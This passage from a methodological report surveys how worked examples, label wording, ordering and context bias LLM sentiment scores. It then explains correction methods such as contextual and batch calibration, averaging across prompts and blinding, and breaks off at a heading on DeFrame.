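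Hiding names can also remove useful information, though. Wu and colleagues compared original earnings calls with versions in which they had masked names, numbers and other details. Even after the cutoff, when there was no leakage to remove, masking weakened the link between sentiment and returns by about 6%. They point out that 10,000 layoffs may be bad news at a struggling retailer but a sign of discipline at a profitable technology company, and a model can't distinguish the two cases without the name. Masking therefore makes the scores less useful for predicting returns, but it's uncertain whether it makes them worse measures of tone, because returns are not gold labels for sentiment. Cao and colleagues didn't compare their scores with human judgements either, so their study doesn't show how accurately even the goal-blind prompt measured tone.

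Running the goal-blind and goal-aware prompts on masked transcripts would be a useful further test. If the advantage before the cutoff depends on remembering what happened to each company, masking should shrink it. The masking would have to be thorough, because GPT-4o mini could still identify the company in 67% of the calls after Wu and colleagues replaced names and other details with placeholders. A procedure that also paraphrased the text and repeatedly checked whether a model could recognise the company reduced that share to 9%.

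## Example labels and their order

Worked examples can shift sentiment scores even when the instruction states no opinion or purpose. The first prompt in this report has two examples, "Subpar acting." labeled Negative and "Beautiful film." labeled Positive. They show the model the format (a text followed by one word), the label set ("Negative" is a possible answer and "terrible" isn't), and which kinds of text get which label. Because each label appears once, they also suggest that the two labels are equally common. Few people intend this when they choose examples, but a model may use it as a clue to the next answer.

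Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, measured how much several of these elements contribute to performance. They put 16 examples in the prompt and altered one element at a time. In most of their set-ups, replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3 to 16 points. In the usual set-up, where the model predicts a label from a text, replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points. Examples help by showing what the texts and labels look like, so leaving them out to avoid bias lowers performance.

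### Four film reviews in a different order

In the best-known demonstration that examples can bias sentiment labels, Zhao and colleagues (2021) drew ten sets of four labeled sentences from film reviews and gave each set to the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 in all 24 possible orders. Reordering the same four examples could raise accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time.

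Zhao and colleagues attribute this instability to three biases. The model favors the label that is more common among the examples (majority label bias), labels near the end of the prompt (recency bias), and label words that were common in its training text (common token bias).

Majority label bias is most extreme when a prompt has a single example, because that example's label is the only one shown. GPT-3 frequently repeated that label. On a task with 14 topics, its average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one.

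Recency bias can be stronger than the bias toward the most common label. When three positive examples were followed by one negative example, GPT-3 labeled nearly 90% of the reviews negative. It also leaned heavily toward negative when two positive examples were followed by two negative ones.

A lean this strong is enough to explain accuracy close to chance. If half the reviews are positive and the model labels a share $p$ of them positive, then

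$$\text{accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \min(p,\, 1-p)$$

With $p = 0.10$, at least 40% of all reviews are positive ones that the model labels negative, so its accuracy can't exceed 60%, however well it tells good reviews from bad ones.

The evidence for common token bias comes mainly from other tasks. On the 14-topic task, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the topics were equally common. How often the model predicted a topic had a correlation of 0.67 with how often the topic's name appeared on the web. Zhao and colleagues found that the three biases together usually cause a simple shift in the model's probabilities. Their remedy, contextual calibration, tries to undo this shift.

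Accuracy varied widely even with 16 examples, and sometimes with the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters.

### How attention could produce these biases

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, propose a mechanism for the majority label and recency biases. It involves attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. A head gives each earlier token a weight, with all the weights summing to one, and adds up the information at those tokens in proportion to the weights:

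$$\text{head output} = \sum_{p} \alpha_p\, v_p$$

Here $\alpha_p$ is the weight on position $p$ and $v_p$ is the information the head takes from it. The proposed process has three steps:

1. In the early layers, the position of each example's label collects features of the text before it. The "Positive" after "Beautiful film." comes to carry information about that review. The last position in the prompt, where the answer will go, collects features of the new text, mixed with some from the examples.
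2. In a few heads in the later layers, the model compares the last position with each label position. The more similar they are, the more weight the label position gets.
3. Those heads copy the label information to the last position in proportion to the weights, which raises the probability of the labels that received the most.

Majority label bias occurs because the weights on positions with the same label add up. Suppose four examples resemble the new review equally, so each gets a weight of 0.25. If three are positive, "Positive" gets 0.75 and "Negative" gets 0.25, whatever the review's sentiment.

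Recency bias arises because the comparison also depends on position, which tends to give later labels more weight. If the last of four examples gets four times the weight of each of the others, the weights are 1/7, 1/7, 1/7 and 4/7. With three positive examples followed by a negative one, "Negative" gets 0.57 and "Positive" gets 0.43, so the one late example outweighs the three earlier ones. These weights are made up, but they produce a bias in the same direction as the one Zhao and colleagues found.

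Yu and Ananiadou tested the account on Llama 7B and GPT-J, using five datasets that included film reviews, Amazon reviews and financial news. They replaced the labels with the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", so the models had to learn the mapping from the examples. In each model they found six attention heads that favoured "foo" and six that favoured "bar", together about 1% of the heads in Llama. Switching off the six that favoured the correct label cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. Removing one "foo" example from the prompt reduced the total attention on "foo" positions and increased the attention on "bar" positions. Moving the "foo" examples further from the new text had a similar effect.

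These heads matter, but Yu and Ananiadou call their account a hypothesis. It can be only part of the explanation, since the two corrections they based on it reduced the majority label bias by just 22% and the recency bias by just 17%. The meaningless labels also limit how far their account applies to ordinary sentiment prompts, where a model can rely on what it already knows about the words "positive" and "negative" and may depend less on these heads.

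If the account is right, the biases should be weakest for texts with an obvious label. A glowing review resembles the positive examples more than the negative ones, and that similarity can outweigh the examples' number and position. A lukewarm review resembles both about equally, so the examples' number and position determine its label.

### What wrong labels do

Min and colleagues found little sign that wrong labels in the examples teach the model the wrong task. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones on 26 datasets for sentiment analysis and other tasks, performance fell by only 0 to 5 points. The models still did much better than they did without examples. The loss was smaller when they drew the random labels in their true proportions, so part of it came from changing how common each label was.

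A year later, Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. They reversed the labels on all the examples, so that positive ones were labelled "negative" and vice versa. Two of their tasks tested sentiment, one with film reviews and the other with the Financial PhraseBank. A model that ignores the examples' labels should keep its usual accuracy, while one that follows them should fall well below 50%. The average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while that of small models hardly changed.

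The two experiments are compatible. In a task with two labels, about half of all random labels are correct, so they follow no consistent rule and the model relies on what it learned in training. Reversed labels follow a consistent rule, which a capable model can learn from the examples. The models also differed. The largest model in Min and colleagues' study was GPT-3, and Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3's accuracy fell no lower than chance when all the labels were reversed. It stopped using its prior knowledge but didn't learn the reversed rule. Labels had some effect even in the earlier study, where GPT-J lost nearly ten points on classification when every label was wrong.

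The result depended on a model's size and also on instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out written requests. The accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31% when all the labels were reversed, while Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version, never fell clearly below chance. Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes a model rely more on what the label words mean. But text-davinci-002, from OpenAI's InstructGPT family, was also trained to follow instructions, and it readily followed the reversed labels, so the details of the training must matter. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) supports this by showing that instruction-tuned models regained much of their ability to follow reversed labels after training on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels.

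In a sentiment prompt, a stray mislabeled example is probably less harmful than a consistent mistake. If every sarcastic review in the examples is labeled positive, a capable model may learn that as a rule. A systematic error confined to one kind of text is also harder to spot on rereading than reversed labels.

### How strong are the biases in newer models?

Guo and Yuan (2026) tested sentiment directly in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*. They gave sentences from film reviews, half of them positive, to five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. With eight examples that alternated between positive and negative, Llama 3 8B answered "positive" 91% of the time and Qwen3.5 9B 88%.

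Neither majority label bias nor recency bias can explain this lean, because the examples contained four of each label and the last one was negative. Guo and Yuan replaced "positive" and "negative" with other pairs of opposites, kept the same example texts, and showed that the label words themselves had a large influence. A model without a lean would use the favourable word about half the time.

| Words for positive / negative | Llama 3 8B, share given the first word | Qwen3.5 9B, share given the first word |
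|---|---|---|
| positive / negative | 91% | 88% |
| kind / cruel | 99% | 100% |
| rich / poor | 99% | 50% |
| light / dark | 54% | 51% |
| strong / weak | 59% | 48% |

This resembles common token bias, except that a word's frequency doesn't predict whether a model will favour it. Across all the models and word pairs, there were 14 lopsided cases where the two words differed greatly in frequency, and the model favoured the more frequent word in only 7 of them. The model's preference before it had seen any examples was a better predictor, matching the direction of the bias in 33 of 45 lopsided cases.

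A clear instruction in the prompt might remove much of the lean. Guo and Yuan used a bare template, with each sentence followed by "Answer:" and a label, and Llama 3's accuracy was close to 50%. A similar model, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 85.4% in Pecher and colleagues' tests, which used a written instruction and no examples. The choice of model also matters. One of the five models, iLLaDA, stayed close to balance with the same examples as Llama 3 and was right 87% to 96% of the time.

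#### More accepted examples, more acceptances

Guo and Yuan's examples were balanced or nearly so. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) deliberately varied the balance, though not for sentiment. Their LLM judge, Llama 3.1 8B, accepted or rejected written answers to questions about videos by comparing them with reference answers. Its prompt contained four examples. Two people also judged 200 answers from each of two datasets, and another language model settled their disagreements.

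| Accepted : rejected examples | Acceptance rate, NExT-QA | Acceptance rate, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 : 2, one set | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| 2 : 2, another set | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 : 1 | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human judgement | 56.5% | 63.5% |

When three of the four examples were labeled as accepted, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 and 19.5 points above the human rate, but it didn't fall below the human rate when three were labeled as rejected. The judged answers were identical each time, so the examples must have caused the increase. On NExT-QA, the increase came from 66 wrong acceptances, offset by only 7 wrong rejections.

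Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tended to accept, so mostly accepted examples strengthened that tendency and mostly rejected ones only cancelled it. Their results give this little support, because with balanced examples the judge sometimes accepted slightly more often than humans did and sometimes slightly less often. They didn't record the probabilities that could show whether the explanation is right.

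The evidence that the effect is one-sided also comes from a single set of examples for each kind of skew. The mostly accepted set had a different mix of question types from the others, and the order of the labels could have differed between sets. But prompts with only one example showed an effect in the same direction, with acceptance rates 5 to 7 points higher when the example was accepted than when it was rejected. For sentiment, this result is a reason to test both skews separately rather than assume they have equal and opposite effects.

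The imbalance can also be unintended. Someone who takes examples at random from past work copies its proportions into the prompt, so a file of mostly favourable reviews gives mostly favourable examples. Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making*, tested prompts of this kind with Qwen3.5 27B, which judged whether individual reasoning steps in object-tracking puzzles were correct. The prompt held 689 examples, of which 77% were labeled correct. The model accepted 98% of the correct steps but caught only 42 of the 104 wrong ones. Its overall accuracy was still 84.9%, because most of the steps it was tested on were correct.

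The model's internal representations of the steps contained enough information to catch more of the errors. When Mo and colleagues passed these representations, with the same examples, to a separate model built for tables of data, it caught 93 of the 104 wrong steps. But they didn't test Qwen with balanced examples, so majority label bias is only a likely explanation for the missed errors. Other results in the same study are harder to explain by majority label bias. On a word-sorting task, for example, the smaller Qwen3.5 9B rejected every step, although 82% of its examples were labeled "correct".

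Examples can also strengthen a preference a model already has. In *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student--AI Dialogues* (2026), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled students' learning styles from their conversations with an AI. GPT-4o already favored the "sensing" style over the "intuitive" one, and adding examples strengthened that preference. With examples, it correctly labeled 112 of 114 sensing learners but none of the 39 intuitive ones. For a different pair of styles, adding examples reversed GPT-4o's preference. The effect on ordinary reviews could be much smaller, because these conversations may contain little evidence of learning style and so leave a lot of room for bias.

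#### Order and position

Order effects look milder in newer models than in the original GPT-3 result. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, including GPT-5 nano, on tasks such as topic classification and mathematics, using ten sets of examples in ten random orders for each task. On average, accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 2.0 points when a set was reordered and 2.3 points when a different set was chosen. GPT-5 nano was among the more sensitive models, at 2.3 points for order and 2.0 for choice of set.

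A standard deviation of 2 points implies a gap of roughly 6 points between the best and worst of ten orders. That is far below the 39-point gap in Zhao and colleagues' most extreme case, but the two are only loosely comparable because the smaller figure is an average across tasks. None of the averaged tasks was sentiment scoring, and accuracy doesn't show which labels the model predicted more often.

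The position of the whole block of examples can also matter. *Where to Show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) reports that when the same five examples appeared in different parts of the prompt, models generally did better with them at the start than at the end of the user's message. On one test of general knowledge, putting them at the very start raised accuracy by 18% compared with using no examples. A researcher who compares two sets of examples should therefore put both in the same place.

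#### Using the bias on purpose

Some researchers deliberately include more examples of one label than of the others. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that language models tend to interpret neutral texts as positive or negative. Its prompts for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash therefore contained two examples of each label plus extra neutral ones. Both models did better than with a single example, and GPT-4o mini improved more.

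The experiment had no condition with equal numbers of each label, so the improvement may come from having more examples rather than from the added ones being neutral. If a model already identifies neutral texts well, more neutral examples could also make it miss mildly positive and negative texts, and the right number to add may differ for every model. The same study found that the choice of a single example mattered more with several labels than with two. With three labels, a single example leaves two of them out.

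None of these studies varied the balance of labels in a sentiment prompt for one of the strongest current models. The evidence indicates a risk for small models and for short prompts without instructions, but it doesn't show how large the shift would be with a leading model and a careful prompt.

### Correct labels on borderline texts

Examples can bias scores even when every label is correct and each label appears equally often. Suppose a prompt has three positive examples, all raves, and three negative ones: a furious complaint and two lukewarm reviews, "It was fine, nothing special" and "Good in parts". A narrow majority of annotators called each lukewarm review negative, so both match their gold labels. Another researcher could have chosen two lukewarm reviews that a narrow majority called positive. Both prompts would pass the same checks for accuracy and balance, but their examples would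 put the line between positive and negative in different places.

Two earlier findings suggest that a model could learn this line from the examples, though neither experiment tested it. Wei and colleagues found that large models could learn mappings from examples with labels such as "foo" and "bar", so they can learn more from examples than which labels are allowed. Under Yu and Ananiadou's account, a new lukewarm review would most closely resemble the two lukewarm examples, so the model would give their label positions the most weight and assign the review their label.

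The closest measurement comes from Temkit's experiments on how earlier yes-or-no verdicts in a conversation affect later ones. The tasks were reviewing code, moderating comments and judging whether meals were healthy. In the expanded version of the study, which covers 12 models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the earlier verdicts changed the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average. The effect was about twice as large on items where the model gave inconsistent answers without any earlier verdicts. Five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty, and in a follow-up experiment the position of the skewed verdicts in the conversation made no difference.

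Those verdicts were earlier answers in the same conversation, not examples chosen to illustrate a label, and nine in ten of them were the same. The experiment therefore shows that judgments of uncertain items are easier to shift, but not that one-sided borderline examples would shift them. It does suggest testing for that effect on uncertain items.

Suppose 40 of 200 reviews are borderline, and a model would normally label half of those 40 positive. If one-sided examples lead it to label all 40 negative, the share of positive labels drops by 10 percentage points. The labels of the 160 clear reviews don't change, so a researcher who spot-checks only obvious cases won't notice the shift.

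The line that examples draw between positive and negative can be intentional. A hotel chain may decide that anything short of enthusiasm is a warning sign, and labeling lukewarm reviews negative conveys that definition well. The shift in scores is a bias when nobody chose the line. A researcher can make the choice visible by stating the rule for lukewarm texts in the instruction. They can instead include borderline examples from both sides of the line, or compare paired prompts whose examples differ only in the borderline texts.

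### Scored reference examples

When a prompt asks for a numerical score, it may include a different text that already has one, with a label such as "This review scored 6 out of 10." This scored example is meant to make scores more consistent, because a 6 has no fixed meaning for a model. Unlike an earlier score for the same text, it doesn't give an answer for the text being scored, but it can still pull the new score up or down.

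Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested reference examples for scoring chatbot answers. GPT-5.4 scored four answers to each of about 1,750 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, and it was right if the best answer alone received the highest score. In the main version, the prompt also included a question of the same type and a scored answer to it, either good or bad.

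| Prompt, one call per answer | Best answer ranked first |
|---|---|
| No reference | 71.7% |
| Good answer as the reference | 72.4% |
| Bad answer as the reference | 73.8% |

The gains are small, and each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the difference between a good and a bad reference could be chance. A reference from a different category did exactly as well as a good one from the same category. Lail and Markham infer that references help by making the model's scoring more consistent in general. When they had GPT-5.4 score every answer eight times and averaged the results, accuracy rose to 81.5% without a reference and 81.7% with a bad answer as the reference. The reference added almost nothing once scores were averaged, which fits the idea that it mainly reduces noise.

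The experiment can't show whether the references raised or lowered the scores overall, because adding a point to all four answers wouldn't change their ranking. Such a shift wouldn't matter to someone looking for the most favourable of four reviews, but it would make a report of average satisfaction wrong by a full point.

A reference could bias sentiment scores in at least two ways. First, its own score may be wrong. If the prompt presents a lukewarm review as a 4 when annotators would give it a 6, a model that follows the reference will probably score other lukewarm reviews too low. Lail and Markham had the judge itself score the good references, in a single call, and a researcher who does the same for sentiment builds any bias the model already has into the references. Second, even a correct score could bias the results. The model might move its scores toward the reference, as it does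 with an anchor, or it might exaggerate the contrast and score an ordinary review higher when the reference is a terrible one. These two effects work in opposite directions, so researchers can't tell from the reference's score alone which way the results will move.

Using the same reference for every text keeps any bias roughly constant, so the texts can still be compared with each other, but their average score can still be biased. Using a different reference for each text, as Lail and Markham did for each question, may let the biases cancel out in the average, but it makes individual scores less comparable. A researcher can measure the bias with paired prompts, one containing a reference with a correct low score and the other a reference with a correct high score.

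## Removing the shift by calibration, averaging and blinding

The labels and examples in a prompt often shift all of a model's scores in the same direction. Calibration estimates the size of this shift and subtracts it from every score. Researchers can also average over prompts that shift scores in opposite directions, or remove whatever causes the shift. None of these methods needs gold labels, but having some allows more exact corrections.

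### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues estimate the push with content-free inputs such as "N/A", which should score 50% positive. Their method, contextual calibration, has four steps:

1. Keep the prompt exactly as it is, examples included, but put "N/A" in place of the text, and record the probability of each label.
2. Do the same with an empty text and with a placeholder for a hidden word, and average the three results.
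3. Score each real text, and divide the probability of each label by that label's average from step 2.
4. Rescale the results so that they sum to one.

Under the two-example prompt from the first section, "N/A" scored 61.8% positive. Using that figure alone, a text that scores 60% positive becomes

$$\frac{0.60/0.618}{0.60/0.618 + 0.40/0.382} = \frac{0.971}{0.971 + 1.047} \approx 0.48$$

and its label flips from positive to negative. The text had scored slightly lower than no text at all. With two labels, the correction is the same as raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.618.

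With four examples in the prompt, contextual calibration raised the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3's average accuracy on film reviews from 59.1% to 79.9%. It raised the 175-billion-parameter version's accuracy only from 93.6% to 94.3%, and with eight examples it lowered that model's accuracy by 0.3 points.

In principle, the method can also remove the influence of a stated opinion. The earlier review had a 60% chance of being negative, and the opinion of a user who is right 80% of the time raised that to 86%. A model that follows Bayes' rule would give "N/A" an 80% chance of being negative, since the opinion is the only evidence. Dividing 0.86 by 0.80 and 0.14 by 0.20, then rescaling, gives back about 60%. But real models don't follow Bayes' rule this closely, and deleting the opinion is easier.

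### When the correction is wrong

The choice of dummy text makes a large difference to accuracy. Zhao and colleagues compared several on film reviews, with one example in the prompt. Calibration raised accuracy from 66.5% to 69.1% with "the" as the dummy text, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.4% with "the man." It would have been hard to guess in advance which would help most.

A dummy text can also carry sentiment. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found that calibrating GPT-J with "N/A" biased it toward "positive" on sentiment tasks. GPT-J must have scored "N/A" as more negative than a text with no sentiment should be, perhaps because people write "N/A" where something is missing, so the calibration overcorrected.

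*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes a different problem with prompts that have slots for two texts. In one task, the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. With "N/A" in both slots, the two texts match, which pushes the model toward a yes. Contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a small Google model, from 81.2% to 56.9% on this task. A sentiment prompt that shows a customer's reply next to the survey question might have the same problem.

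Many closed models return text without probabilities. A researcher could estimate the probabilities by asking for the same label many times, but 100 answers give a probability only to within about ten percentage points, and every real text would need 100 calls as well.

The shift estimated for one text may not apply to others, even if the estimate is perfect. Contextual calibration subtracts the same amount from the log-odds of every text, so it can't change which of two texts scores higher. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (Gundem, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time because it mostly ranks texts the wrong way round. Moving the cut-off can raise its accuracy to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The paper's alternative method also multiplies the log-odds by a factor learned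 from the prompt's labeled examples. On five-level film-review sentiment, this method raised the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Qwen2 7B from 25% to 44%, because the learned factor was negative and reversed the model's ranking.

Several of the biases in earlier sections vary from text to text. A party or company name inside a text pushes that text's score by its own amount, which scoring "N/A" can't reveal. When Filip and colleagues changed the language or citizenship in the prompt, the open models' scores moved toward the middle of the scale. Undoing that would mean spreading the scores back out rather than shifting them all by the same amount.

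### Calibrating with the corpus itself

Fei and colleagues replace "N/A" with random words from the texts to be scored. Their method, domain-context calibration, draws as many words as an average text contains, has the model score the resulting nonsense, and repeats this 20 times. If $C$ is the prompt and $r_1, \dots, r_M$ are the random texts, the estimated bias toward label $y$ and the corrected label for a text $x$ are

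$$\bar P(y \mid C) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} P(y \mid r_j, C), \qquad \hat y = \arg\max_y \frac{P(y \mid x, C)}{\bar P(y \mid C)}$$

The words come from the same corpus because the subject of a text can also bias a model. Medical notes are full of words that people mostly use when writing about illness, so a model choosing between "sick" and "healthy" may lean toward "sick" for almost any note. About half the tweets in one dataset were hateful, but GPT-J gave random words from that dataset a 95% probability of being hateful. It did not have this bias with random English words. Film reviews caused no such bias either, so random words from the corpus may help less with ordinary reviews than with, say, complaints to a bank.

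When the prompt included a written instruction, domain-context calibration raised the average macro F1 of the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 from 64.1 to 68.1 across three tweet tasks (detecting hate, irony and offensive language). Contextual calibration lowered it to 56.7.

Zhou and colleagues use no dummy text at all. Their batch calibration averages each label's log-probability over a batch of $M$ real texts and subtracts the average from each text's own log-probability:

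$$\text{score}(y, x_i) = \log P(y \mid x_i, C) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\log P(y \mid x_k, C)$$

Batch calibration assigns each text the label with the highest calibrated score. It takes no extra model calls, since the researcher has to score the texts anyway, and about ten unlabeled texts were enough for good results. On film reviews, it raised the average accuracy of PaLM 2-L, a larger Google model, from 93.2% to 95.8%, and reduced the standard deviation across five choices of examples from 5.2 to 0.6 points. Contextual calibration did equally well on these reviews, and batch calibration's advantage came from tasks that compare several texts.

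Batch calibration can erase a true imbalance in the corpus. With two labels, it sets the batch's average log-odds to zero, whether the average was high because of the prompt or because the texts are favourable. Suppose an unbiased model scores 100 hotel reviews. It gives log-odds of +3 to 60 enthusiastic reviews, +1 to 30 mildly positive ones and −3 to 10 negative ones, so every label is right. Batch calibration subtracts the average, 1.8, from each score. The mildly positive reviews then have log-odds of −0.8 and are labelled negative, and the positive share falls from 90% to 60%.

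Calibration can distort comparisons even more. If a researcher calibrates two hotels' reviews separately, both hotels' average log-odds become zero, and any difference between the averages disappears. Subtracting the same amount from both hotels' scores preserves the difference. Domain-context calibration carries some of the same risk, because random words from a file of complaints are mostly negative.

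### Calibration on newer models

Guo and Yuan tested both contextual and batch calibration in their study of label words, which covered sentiment and safety labels. In 45 cases, a model gave at least 80% of the texts the same label and was right little more than half the time. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of these cases. Batch calibration restored the balance between labels in all 45 but restored accuracy in only 36. In the other nine, the remaining differences between texts carried no information about the right label. The test suited batch calibration, because each label was correct for half the texts.

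Calibration seems to improve accuracy less after instruction tuning. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on yes-no, entailment and multiple-choice questions, none of them about sentiment. Averaged over their ten datasets, batch calibration raised the base version's accuracy by 6.5 points and the instruction-tuned version's by 1.3. Contextual calibration added about one point to each.

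For framing bias, the balance of the answers matters more than accuracy. On the six yes-no and entailment datasets, the instruction-tuned model would have had to change an average of 16% of its answers to match the true proportions. Contextual calibration reduced this to 11% and batch calibration to 9.5%, so more than half of the imbalance remained with either method.

Bhatt and Ivanova also applied corrections estimated under one prompt format to another. The corrections kept at least 80% of their benefit in only about one case in ten, so a researcher who rewords a prompt has to calibrate again.

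Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, tested contextual calibration on three sentiment datasets and two on hateful or offensive language. It lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 8B by 2.9 points. It also made the model less consistent. When they reversed the numbering of the labels, so that 1 meant "very positive" instead of "very negative", the share of answers that changed was 3.3 points higher with calibration than without. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that domain-context and batch calibration generally did better than contextual calibration on five-level film-review sentiment, using Llama 3.1 8B. Both still performed poorly on tasks where the label names were several tokens long.

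These tests did not calibrate models that reason before answering. Such a model's reasoning usually determines its label, so the label's probability is close to one by the time the model writes it. Any bias is then already in the reasoning, and correcting the final probabilities can't remove it.

### Asking both ways and changing the order

Averaging needs only the model's answers, so it works with closed models and reasoning models too. To cancel a lean toward yes, a researcher can ask "Is this review positive?" and "Is this review negative?" in separate calls, and compute

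$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[P(\text{yes} \mid \text{positive?}) + 1 - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{negative?})\Big]$$

Suppose a review deserves a positive score of 0.55 and the model adds 0.10 to the probability of a yes answer to either question. Asking whether the review is positive gives 0.65. Asking whether it is negative gives 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55, which converts to a positive score of 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. The average of the two positive scores is 0.55, the correct score. If the model adds different amounts for the two questions, half of the difference remains in the average.

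A neutral review (no to both questions) and a mixed one (yes to both) would each score 0.5, so anyone who needs to tell them apart should keep the two answers as well as the average.

A list of labels can be presented in both orders, and numbered labels can swap numbers. For examples, the simplest scheme is to move the first one to the end and score the text again, until every example has been last once. If the examples include equal numbers of each label, each label comes last equally often, which should cancel most of the recency bias. Reordering does not reduce majority label bias, because a prompt with three positive examples and one negative one has the same imbalance in any order.

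Order still matters for recent models. Wang and colleagues asked ten of them to sort 200 film-review sentences into five sentiment levels, with 25 examples in the prompt. Reversing the numbering of the labels changed 8.5% of GPT-5.4's answers and 19.5% of Llama 4 Maverick's. Across the ten models, between 10% and 33% of answers changed at least once over four orders of the same examples. Some of this is noise, since two identical runs at a temperature of 0.7 disagreed on up to 16% of sentences. The effect of the numbering clearly exceeded the noise for only six of the ten models. Reasoning didn't solve the problem, at least for Qwen3 8B. Its reasoning version was 3 percentage points more accurate than the standard one, but the share of answers that changed when the numbering was reversed was 9.4 percentage points higher.

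These percentages measure prompt sensitivity, not how far the average score moved. Averaging over the two numberings lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by 1.1 points, and averaging over example orders lowered it by 0.4, so the reason to average is to cancel bias.

### Voting across prompts

A researcher can also write several prompts that mean the same thing and take the most common label. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, measures how well such prompts agree, which Liu calls inter-prompt reliability, by analogy with agreement between human annotators. For prompts $i$ and $j$ and $N$ texts, the agreement is

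$$\text{PAR}_{i,j} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[p_i(x) = p_j(x)\big]$$

where $p_i(x)$ is the label that text $x$ gets under prompt $i$. The measure is the average over all pairs of prompts, reported together with the spread.

Liu wrote 20 equivalent prompts, ten formal and ten conversational, for sorting 500 questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a person or a number. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% depending on the prompt. Two single prompts agreed on 71% of questions on average, while two votes over ten prompts each agreed on about 95%. Part of that increase may come from overlap between the groups of ten, since two groups would share five prompts on average if Liu drew them at random from the same 20. Voting also raised accuracy by roughly 9%.

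This task depends on interpretation, as sentiment does, but it isn't sentiment scoring. In Liu's other task, rating the truth of political claims on a six-level scale, accuracy stayed near 30% and varied little with the wording. Liu calls this "stubborn consistency" and warns that voting can reinforce it.

Suppose, for example, that half of a set of reviews are positive, and three prompts shift the measured positive share in different directions. Now suppose all three prompts also list "negative" first, which lowers that share by six points each time.

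| Prompt | Positive share, separate leans only | Positive share, with the shared lean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 58% | 52% |
| B | 44% | 38% |
| C | 48% | 42% |
| Average | 50% | 44% |

Averaging scores across prompts cancels the biases specific to each prompt but leaves the bias they share unchanged. Adding more prompts of the same kind would not remove this shared bias, and comparing the prompts with each other would not reveal it.

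Voting can even make a shared error more likely. If each of nine prompts independently has a 60% chance of mislabeling a lukewarm review as negative, the majority vote will be wrong 73% of the time. Prompts for a vote should therefore differ in anything that might bias the label, such as the order of the answer options, and not only in style. Even Liu's most and least accurate prompts for GPT-4o mini list the six answer types in the same order.

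### Blinding the prompt

Blinding means leaving information that suggests an answer out of the prompt. The prompt contains a definition of the score, the possible labels and the text, but not the researcher's hypothesis, the planned use of the scores, earlier scores or, where possible, the names of authors, parties and companies. Unlike calibration, blinding does not require estimating how much each item would have moved the scores. It is also more dependable than telling the model to ignore such information, since warnings and self-audits had mixed results in the earlier experiments.

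Each text should also get a new conversation, with no earlier texts or verdicts in it, to avoid the pull of earlier verdicts that Temkit measured. Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, tested a related shortcut, putting several texts in one prompt. Their models decided which studies belonged in a literature review. Grouping the studies changed the models' behaviour more than stating how common relevant studies were, and the change depended on the actual proportion of relevant studies. If the same holds for sentiment, grouping could affect a mostly favourable set of reviews differently from a mixed one. Batch calibration avoids this problem despite its name, because the model can score each text in a separate call before the researcher averages the results.

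Blinding can introduce a bias of its own when it removes relevant context. "Unpredictable" is praise for a film's plot but a complaint about a car's steering, and "Great, another update" may be sincere or sarcastic depending on the message it replies to. Without the product or the conversation, the model has to guess, and its guesses may all lean positive or all lean negative.

A researcher can often keep the useful part of the context. Replacing an airline's name with "a budget airline" preserves the kind of business and hides most of the reputation. The prompt must still define the score. If the task is to judge whether news is good for investors, the researcher has to state that, but can leave out that the scores will go into a regression on stock returns. For a reply in a conversation, the researcher can keep the previous message and remove the earlier sentiment labels.

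Blinding does not remove every influence. The model may still recognise a company from details in the text, and every prompt has to name the labels in some order. Blinding therefore works best together with balancing, which deals with the influences that have to stay in the prompt.

### DeFrame: having the model consider the opposite wording

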